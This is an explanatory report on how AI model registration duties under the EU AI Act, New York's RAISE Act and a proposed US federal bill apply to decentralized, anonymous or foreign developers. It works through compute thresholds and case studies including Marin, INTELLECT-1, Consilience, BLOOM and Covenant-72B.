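# AI model registration when the developer is a decentralized collective, anonymous or abroad

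## What AI model registration asks for and what it assumes

AI model registration is a legal duty to file information about an advanced AI model, or about its developer, with a public authority. Other industries have long had similar duties. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for national registers of AI models, cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires food facilities to register a name, an address and contact details, and the EU's chemicals rules, under which suppliers register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Registration also helps with legal action, because a company that registers has to name an agent who can accept court papers on its behalf, and serving those papers begins a lawsuit or a public enforcement action.

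Registration assumes there is somebody to register. This is rarely a problem for a food plant, which has an owner and a street address. But an AI model is a set of files that strangers can produce together over the internet, a developer can publish under an invented name, or a company can release from a country where the regulator has no power. In these cases, it may be unclear which person or body must file and answer for the contents (the registrant), or what the authority could do if nobody filed.

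In the EU and the United States, two duties matter most as of December 2026. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission, its executive body, of models above a certain size. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require the largest developers to file a disclosure statement. A bill in Congress would create a federal version of the New York duty.

### Models, weights and training compute

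An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer has no practical way to recall an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's machines.

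Lawmakers needed a test for which models are advanced enough to matter, and they settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate it fairly easily, even before the model exists. For most language models a rule of thumb is enough:

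C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P is the number of active parameters.

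A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half of peak speed gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The choice of method matters more when many people share the work, because the hardware method requires records from everyone who contributed a machine. The rule of thumb requires only the model's size and the amount of training text, which an outsider can often look up if the project publishes its training details.

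### The EU's notification duty

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and classes it as a model with "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the model's provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will.

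Because of that last alternative, the filing can fall due before training ends. Developers have to plan training at this scale and reserve computers in advance, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts. Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, so the two weeks begin with the estimate, perhaps months before the model is finished. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross it.

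The filing is short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider who thinks the model poses no systemic risk after all can attach arguments, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, but carries the burden of proof. The other duties that come with the classification continue to apply while the Commission decides.

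Compute is harder to count than the short form suggests. The total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If a model is made by merging the weights of several others, the compute used for each of them counts too. Experiments that only taught the researchers something do not count. An outsider can't work out these details from the rule of thumb, because only people who took part in the work or kept its records know, for example, how many samples were discarded.

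The duty falls on the "provider". Under the Act, this can be an individual, a company, a public agency or any "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. The definition doesn't require an "other body" to be a registered company. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. When a developer uploads a model to somebody else's online repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. Providers outside the EU have the same duty and must appoint an authorized representative in the EU. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, a condition that matters for hobbyists who give models away.

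A developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, but the notification can be due long before then. The European Commission therefore expects notice from those who are training, or planning to train, a model subject to notification that they intend to place on the market. This works for a company with a release plan, but the members of a loose project may not decide who will publish the model, or under whose name, until training is over.

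People who modify someone else's model can become providers too. As a guide, the Commission counts them as providers if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission says few modifications reach that level so far. But a long series of contributions, each below a third, could produce a very different model without making any contributor its provider.

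Article 52 contains no revenue test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemptions for free and open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. A collective with no money that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and put it on the EU market would have to notify the Commission, just as Google would. If it did not, the Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines.

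The guidelines date from July 2025, and the EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The changes described in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) affect other parts of the law, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. A provider about to file should still check the current wording of Article 52.

### New York's disclosure statement

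New York's duty belongs to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. The registration clause is § 1428 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From January 1, 2027, no "large frontier developer" may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The statement must contain:

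- the identity of the developer and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- for a privately held company, everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years (a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more);
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact.

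The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. It also pays a share of the office's running costs. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the duty applies to a company. The state's attorney general can seek larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which Wiley Rein reads as also covering a missing disclosure statement.

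Unlike the EU filing, which covers the model, the New York filing covers the people behind it. None of the items listed in § 1428 concerns compute, data or capabilities, although the office may ask for more. An anonymous developer could in principle answer every question about compute in the EU filing and still be unable to complete the first line of New York's form without giving up anonymity.

Who has to file depends on three nested terms in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A "person" can be an individual, company, partnership, association, committee, or any other nongovernmental organization or "group of persons acting in concert". A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a broadly capable model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its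 affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The first definition is broad enough to cover almost any collective. A group can act in concert without a charter or a bank account, though it is debatable whether strangers who merely run the same software do so. The second is harder to apply because it requires that "the person" has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. A volunteer who supplies one part in ten thousand of a training run has not used 10^26 operations, but the group as a whole has, and perhaps so has a coordinator who started the run. New York could therefore treat the collective as a frontier developer without treating each member as one. The third definition is more of a problem.

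### When the law exempts the developer

A collective that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on donated computers, published the weights and earned nothing would be a person under New York law and plausibly a frontier developer. It would fall outside § 1428 without hiding or evading anything, because that section applies only to large frontier developers and the legislature chose a revenue test for size.

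The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the transparency report goes on the developer's own website, so it is not registration, and the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A small developer that ignored these duties would face little risk of a penalty under this statute. The daily penalty in § 1428 does apply to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required filing, but the act's definitions don't include that term, and the section requires filings only from large frontier developers.

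The revenue test is less clear if rich companies join a collective. An affiliate's revenue counts toward the $500 million, but an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A large company that lends a collective some chips is probably not an affiliate. If the company is one of the persons acting in concert, however, the state could argue that its revenue counts as the group's, and the statute does not settle whether it does.

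There is a reasonable case for exempting small developers. A revenue test spares young firms some paperwork, and because training at 10^26 operations is expensive, developers that train at that scale will usually have high revenue. But the test also exempts a start-up with billions from investors and no sales. Part of the registration gap for collectives therefore comes from exemption rather than evasion. A legislature can end an exemption by rewriting the threshold, but a covered developer that doesn't register is an enforcement problem, which is harder to solve.

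### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill closest to New York's law, has a similar gap. It would apply to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. The bill does not define "entity", and it omits New York's phrase about groups acting in concert. A court might still read the word to include an unincorporated group, but a collective could dispute that reading in a way it could not under New York's law.

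The registration duty would again bind only large frontier developers. Over the preceding 36 months, such a developer must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The lower revenue threshold would cover some heavily funded start-ups that New York's law does not cover. A collective without revenue would stay exempt. It might also fall below the spending threshold, because members who donate time on machines they already own may leave it with hardly any expenditure to count. The bill would let the Commerce Department official in charge raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

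The disclosure statement is nearly a copy of New York's, with annual renewal and a penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill is stricter on smaller developers than New York's law is. Any frontier developer, large or not, that failed to publish a transparency report would face the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day. The bill would also displace much of the state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the statutes the preemption clause targets.

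None of this is law yet. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five co-sponsors, including Trahan, and the bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. A competing draft from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

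### A fuller registry

The EU and New York ask for little. McKernon and colleagues wanted a register that would tell governments a good deal about the models themselves. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year, on pain of a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover. Each entry would hold:

- basic information on the developing organization;
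- whether the model is open source;
- its size in parameters and a high-level description of its architecture;
- the compute for training, retraining and post-training;
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data;
- general information about the hardware;
- the security standards that protect the model's key components;
- the developer's evaluations and benchmarks, with methods and results;
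- what the model does;
- how the developer monitors it after deployment.

Some of these fields are easier to fill in than others. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can work out its size and architecture and run benchmarks on it. The provenance of the data and the hardware used are harder to establish, and if many people took part, possibly nobody has the whole record. The last field makes sense only if somebody is still looking after the model once it is released. A fine set as a percentage of turnover is zero for a developer with no turnover. McKernon and colleagues also wanted third parties who use a frontier model to verify that it is registered, which would put some pressure on developers whom a fine would not affect.

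### Distributed and decentralized training

Press reports and company announcements often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably. For registration the difference is large.

In distributed training, a single organization directs a training run across several distant sites, as when a company splits the training of one model between its data centers in Iowa and Oregon. The engineering is difficult because the sites must keep their copies of the weights synchronized over long-distance connections. The law is easy to apply, though, because the company planned the run, knows what hardware it used, and will release the model under its own name.

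In decentralized training, the computers belong to many independent parties. Suppose a project publishes its training software and 200 people in 30 countries connect their own machines, each processing a share of the data and sending back updates to the common weights. No single owner could produce the hardware records for the whole run. There may still be a coordinator who wrote the software, chose the data and decides when to stop, in which case the project is much like a company that gets its computing power from many outside suppliers. Some projects are also permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without approval or an identity check, so even the coordinator may not know who the participants are.

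The way a model was trained is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it has an obvious registrant. A decentralized project can have one, and a model trained on a single computer cluster can have none if its owner publishes it anonymously.

### Four questions for every case

The first question about any model is whether a duty applies to it, which depends on its compute, its developer's revenue and where people can get it. If a duty applies, or would apply if the thresholds changed, whether registration can work depends on four further questions.

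1. **Is there someone to name?** New York's form begins with the developer's identity, and the EU's duty attaches to whoever releases the model under its own name or trademark. A company satisfies both without thinking about it. For a collective the candidates are the coordinator, the group itself or the individual contributors, and the choice decides who pays if the filing is false.

2. **Does that person know the answers?** Someone may be easy to identify and still be unable to say how much compute went into a model or where the data came from. The EU's 30% margin and the rule of thumb make the compute figure forgiving. Most of the fields that McKernon and colleagues propose are less so.

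3. **Can the authority reach them?** A daily penalty works on a developer with assets or business within the authority's territory. It does little to a person whose legal name nobody knows, or to a company abroad that can do without the market in question.

4. **Is there a moment at which they must file?** Under Article 52 it comes when the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, and in New York the statement must be on file before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. Both rules suit a run that someone planned, with a start date and a budget. A network that keeps training for as long as volunteers turn up may pass 10^25 FLOP on a day that nobody chose, with nobody counting.

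## Marin, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience: collectives with an organization behind them

Many AI projects that call themselves open, collective or decentralized have an obvious registrant. Outsiders may propose experiments or lend computers, but an organization with a legal name chooses the design and the training data, decides who takes part, and publishes the weights. Marin, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience all roughly fit this description. Marin opens its research to outsiders, and the other two were trained on outsiders' machines.

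*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "decentralized" both for projects that pool computers from independent parties and for a tech giant or government that combines its own data centers, so the word doesn't show whether a project has an organization behind it.

### Marin

Marin is an open project for building language models, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, ended on November 5, 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, as Dial reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). That was almost four weeks ahead of the announced date. The run used about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's notification threshold. (The rule of thumb gives 2.5 ×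 10^24, well within the 30% error that the EU allows.)

On its page on Hugging Face, the main online repository for AI models, Marin invites anyone who shares its aims to try out an architecture, a training algorithm or a dataset. An outsider first describes the proposed experiment in a public post and predicts the result, then submits code that runs a tiny version and estimates the cost of the full one. Under Marin's published guidelines, the full experiment goes ahead only if the code passes review. Marin also warns that it is unlikely to accept speculative changes that aren't tied to an agreed problem.

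Anyone can propose an experiment, but the project's maintainers decide what runs on the big machines. Open Athena, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI to academia, does most of the work. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) states that the non-profit employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. There were ten at launch. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) credits some of them by name, including Larry Dial, who led the architecture and training recipe, and Will Held, who found most of the source data and ran the experiments that determined the final mixture. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains that the team started from 152 open datasets and used just over 1,000 small training experiments to work out how often to sample each kind of text. An authority that asked Open Athena what went into the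 model would get an unusually full answer.

The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing time, on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips at CoreWeave, a cloud company. The donation should not complicate registration much, because paying for chips is not the same as developing a model. A single team ran the whole cluster, so one organization could produce the hardware records. Dial describes a plan with about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. If the model had been large enough for Article 52, Open Athena would have known before the run started.

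Marin releases its models' weights. Its earlier models are on a Marin account on Hugging Face, but Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, came out under Open Athena's own account on October 29, 2026, as Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) shows. If the 535-billion-parameter model is also released under that account, Open Athena will be its provider under the EU's AI Act.

The registrant was less obvious in mid-2025, when Stanford, Hall and Liang were all plausible. Marin was training a 32-billion-parameter model with one full-time engineer and a few PhD students who gave advice when their dissertations allowed, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin joined Open Athena around that time, so a registration filed at the start of the run might have needed a new registrant by the end.

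### INTELLECT-1 and Prime Intellect's later models

INTELLECT-1 was decentralized in the stricter sense, because 30 independent contributors, both companies and individuals, supplied the computers. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that at most 14 nodes ran at once, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips among them, in five countries on three continents.

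Ordinary training synchronizes the machines after every step, which internet connections are too slow for. INTELLECT-1 used a method called DiLoCo instead:

1. Every node starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data, for about 38 minutes, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. The nodes average their changes. With k nodes, the average is Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
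4. An optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

The exchange took one to seven minutes. Together with compression, the method cut network traffic by a factor of 400. Each node's work shifts all the weights a little, and the averaging mixes it with everybody else's, so no contributor makes an identifiable part of the model. A regulator therefore could not sensibly ask 30 contributors to register their own portions.

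It would not need to, because Prime Intellect managed the project closely. The company approved the nodes, which connected through a shared virtual private network (a closed network that runs over the internet). Each node sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. New nodes joined only every few days, and the others paused while a new node copied the current weights. Prime Intellect was therefore well placed to know which machines took part and when. It also knew how efficiently they ran, which is an input to the hardware method of estimating compute.

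Prime Intellect and a few partners made the design and data choices. Half of the technical report's twelve authors list Prime Intellect as their affiliation, and most of the others worked at the AI companies Arcee AI, Hugging Face and Together AI. Prime Intellect published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the data on its own Hugging Face account.

Its next models relied less on the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Scattered machines generated the trial answers, software checked that their operators had done the computation honestly, and a central group of computers updated the weights. For INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, Prime Intellect used 512 chips in a single cluster. By July 2026 the company had raised over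 $150 million and reported more than $100 million in annualized revenue from selling computing and training tools, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). A regulator could easily find the company, but its revenue is far below the $500 million at which New York's registration duty begins.

### Consilience and the Psyche network

Nous Research, an American AI start-up, began training Consilience in May 2025 on Psyche, a network it had built for training models over the internet. It planned to train a dense model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Marin's run used and about half the EU threshold. Nous chose the architecture and assembled the training data from public collections of web text and code. Only participants it had approved could contribute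 computers. The intermediate weights were published on Hugging Face under the name of the Psyche Foundation.

Psyche's "coordinator" is a program on the Solana blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The program keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. A coordinator in the legal sense has to be a person or an organization, because a program can't be held responsible for a false filing. For Consilience, the natural candidate is Nous Research, which designed and started the run. But the weights carry the Psyche Foundation's name, and the EU's definition depends partly on whose name a model carries, so there could be a dispute over which of the two organizations should file.

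Nous later used the Psyche network to post-train Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model it released in December 2025. It started from a base model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so Hermes 4.3 is weaker evidence than Consilience that such a network can produce large models.

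### BLOOM

BLOOM (2022) is a harder case because BigScience, the collective behind it, had no legal entity of its own. BigScience described itself as neither a consortium nor an incorporated entity. More than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries worked on the 176-billion-parameter model, and working groups chose the design and assembled text in 46 human languages. The company Hugging Face started the project and coordinated much of it, and French public research bodies provided the supercomputer. The weights were released under BigScience's name. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, which gives about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

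### Who the EU would treat as the provider

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover joint projects in one short example, in which different people or organizations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium" that then places it on the market. The provider is usually the coordinator, but it might instead be the collaborative or the consortium itself. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment but lists no factors to weigh. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) suggests that contracts between the members would matter, which is plausible, though the example doesn't mention them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

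Applied to the four projects, the guidance gives these results:

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Likely provider | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.7 × 10^24 | Open Athena, if it releases the weights | the Marin project as a body |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Prime Intellect | the group of contributors |
| Consilience | 4.8 × 10^24 (planned) | Nous Research | the Psyche Foundation |
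| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | Hugging Face, as coordinator | BigScience |

The guidelines' simplest case, in which one actor develops a model and places it on the market, fits Open Athena and Prime Intellect well enough that they hardly need the consortium example. The people who lent machines or suggested experiments look more like suppliers than consortium members. The choice between coordinator and consortium would matter for BLOOM, however.

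None of the four would require notifying the Commission, because all are below 10^25 FLOP. INTELLECT-1 is also below 10^23, the level from which the Commission generally treats a text model as general-purpose. The developer of a freely licensed open-weight model between the two thresholds must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but doesn't have to appoint an authorized representative if it is outside the EU. The EU could therefore have no local contact for Open Athena until Marin trained a model with about four times as much compute as this one. Open Athena would then have to notify the Commission and appoint a representative.

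Open Athena might reply that it is a research non-profit, and that giving weights away is not a commercial activity. It could cite a footnote in the guidelines, according to which the Commission, when it settled on 10^23 FLOP, set aside several smaller models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But the footnote explains a threshold and creates no exemption. The Act covers models supplied free of charge, and the Commission accepts in the Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, that a non-profit can act commercially. Relying on this argument would, on balance, be risky for a non-profit that regularly releases large models for anyone to use.

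### If the consortium itself is the provider

If the Commission decided that BigScience, not Hugging Face, was the provider of BLOOM, BigScience would have to count as an "other body" under the Act's definition. That phrase can be read to include groups without legal personality, because it would add little if it covered only legal persons, which the definition already lists. A defendant could argue that it means only other public bodies, because it comes straight after "public authority" and "agency". The broader reading seems better, since nothing in the phrase limits it to the public sector, but no court has settled the point for AI models.

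Filing would be fairly easy on this reading, since one member could send in the compute estimate for the group. Penalizing the group for a missing or false filing would be harder. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A group with no turnover could still be fined up to €15 million, but it might have no assets to pay with. Under EU competition law, if a trade association can't pay a fine based on its members' turnover, the Commission can collect from the members under certain conditions. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, so the Commission would probably have to rely on national laws about unincorporated groups, which differ from country to country.

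It would also have to decide who the members were. BigScience had over 1,000 participants, some of whom presumably did very little, and INTELLECT-1's contributors joined and left during the training run. Holding each of them responsible for the whole model would be harsh and discourage people from helping.

Treating the coordinator as the provider is the better default because it avoids most of this. But the coordinator then has to answer for records and conduct that it may only partly control, and Hugging Face might have hesitated to organize BLOOM on those terms. The rule also gives projects some reason to avoid having a coordinator, for instance by letting strangers join without approval. Even then, if somebody chose the data and published the weights, the rule could still apply to them.

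## Covenant-72B: a training run open to anyone

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72.7 billion parameters that a group called Covenant AI trained over the internet on strangers' computers. Anyone with powerful enough chips could join without approval, earn crypto tokens and leave without giving a name, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved everyone who lent a machine to INTELLECT-1 or Consilience. *Covenant-72B*, the March 2026 technical report (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026), describes the run as the largest collaborative pretraining run over the internet so far, at about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) puts the training compute at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

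Covenant AI was a fairly clear candidate for registrant, even though the run was open to anyone, because it designed the model, chose the data and published the weights. The harder problem arose a month after the report, when Covenant AI left the network it had used and other people carried on there without it.

### One round of training

The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for AI-related work. Bittensor is divided into 128 "subnets", each a separate project with its own token. Covenant AI operated Subnet 3 under the name Templar. Training there took about 6,190 rounds, and each round went like this:

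1. A peer (one participant's group of chips, running one copy of the model) starts from the current shared weights and downloads the training text assigned to it.
2. The peer trains its copy for 30 steps, in a window of 20 minutes. Each step covers 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a peer gets through about 11.8 million tokens per round.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its update, which it compresses more than 146-fold.
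4. It uploads the compressed update to its own online storage folder, where all the other peers can read it.
5. A validator, a participant that has put up tokens as a stake, scores the updates and selects at most 20.
6. All peers download the selected updates and apply their average, so everyone ends up with the same weights again.
7. The blockchain pays the peers in tokens according to their scores.

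The averaging works much as it did for INTELLECT-1. A learning rate, α, sets how far the average update moves the shared weights.

To join, a participant only had to open a storage folder and post its location and a reading key on the blockchain, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run. The blockchain holds a time-stamped record of who took part and where their updates were. The updates were stored in folders at Cloudflare, an ordinary American internet company.

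The compression method, SparseLoCo, builds on DiLoCo, which Prime Intellect used. It splits an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. An uncompressed block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. Each number sent takes 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or 146 times less. The peer keeps what it left out and adds 95% of it to its next update, so small changes that keep pointing in the same direction add up and are eventually sent. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round, and the chips were training 94.5% of the time.

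Strangers who earn tokens for updates have a reason to fake them, which the scoring system, Gauntlet, is meant to prevent. The validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's update. It can test only some of the peers in each round, so it also keeps a running ranking. To catch peers that copy others, it compares the improvement on the text assigned to a peer with the improvement on other text. A peer whose update helps more with the other text gets a negative score. The software also rescales each update to a typical size so that one very large update can't dominate the average.

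### How many people took part

Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, mentions "20+" participants, while Lidin and colleagues count at least 70. The first number is close to how many took part at any one time. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. Peers came and went, and Lidin and colleagues counted every different account number that contributed over the whole run.

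Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because an account number can pass from one owner to another. But 70 could also be too high, because nobody checked identities and a single company could have run several peers under different account numbers. The number of people or firms behind Covenant-72B is therefore unknown, probably even to Covenant AI.

Each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centers, so hobbyists with gaming computers couldn't take part. Some peers had more than eight. With an average of 16.9 peers, about 135 chips were doing useful work at a time.

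### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centers, K2 and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows three of the seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

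| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet, approved peers | 6 × 10^22 | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | internet, approved peers | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | internet, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| K2 | data center | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
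| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | data center | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the earlier internet-trained models and about as well as the two trained in data centers. The comparison isn't tightly controlled, because the models were trained on different text. A fine-tuned chat version beats the K2 and Llama 2 chat models at following instructions and solving competition mathematics problems, but K2's chat model scores much higher on grade-school arithmetic problems (79.0% against 63.9%).

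Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B is weak by 2026 standards, and no law discussed so far would require it to be registered. It matters because it shows that unvetted strangers can train a large model without ruining it, which had been in some doubt.

### Who controlled what

Anyone could join, but the peers decided very little:

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Covenant AI |
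| Training data | Covenant AI, which prepared the text and assigned it to peers |
| Learning rate, including changes during the run | Covenant AI |
| Validation | Covenant AI wrote the rules, and validators with a stake in the subnet applied them |
| Storage of updates | each peer, in its own Cloudflare folder |
| Fine-tuning | Covenant AI, off the network |
| Publication | Covenant AI, on its own Hugging Face account, under a license that lets anyone use the model |
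| Upgrades to the Bittensor network | three people connected with Bittensor |

The changes to the learning rate are the best evidence that someone was directing the run. Fewer peers took part than Covenant AI had planned for, so reaching the token target would take more steps. Partway through, the team held each peer's learning rate flat for 13,500 steps, then resumed lowering it. Later, when progress stalled, they cut α from 1 to 0.65.

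The choice of data also mattered. The peers trained on ordinary web text for most of the run. At the end, Covenant AI switched them to a mixture of about 14 billion tokens it had assembled from instructions, code, mathematics and other selected material. This mixture was little more than 1% of the training text, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below both data-center models on that test.

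### Could Covenant AI or a peer register?

The European Commission's guidance usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, which here is clearly Covenant AI. Covenant AI also published the weights under its own name. If a registration duty had applied to the run, Covenant AI could have met most of it, while a single peer could have met almost none of it.

The technical report names its authors, including the founder, Sam Dare, so there are people to write to. It is less clear what kind of body Covenant AI is. *Checkpoint-One* calls it a community that develops three platforms, and the technical report gives an email address but no registered company or office. The EU's definition of a provider is broad enough to cover an informal team, or Dare personally. New York's form would be harder to complete, because it requires a principal place of business and, for a private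 company, the owners of 5% or more.

A peer appears in the run as an account number and a storage folder. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*, a market report published by the crypto firm FalconX, describes the peers as "potentially anonymous". Account numbers change hands, so they aren't reliable even as pseudonyms.

Covenant AI knows the exact number of parameters but can only estimate the number of tokens, because peers send in updates without a log of their work and some tune their software to process more text than expected. When Covenant AI notices this, it shortens those peers' time window, which also makes the estimate more reliable. It then corrects the estimate for failed uploads. A rough check using the published figures (6,190 rounds × 16.9 peers × 11.8 million tokens) gives 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the reported total. The EU allows an error of 30%, so a discrepancy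 of this size could be acceptable in a filing.

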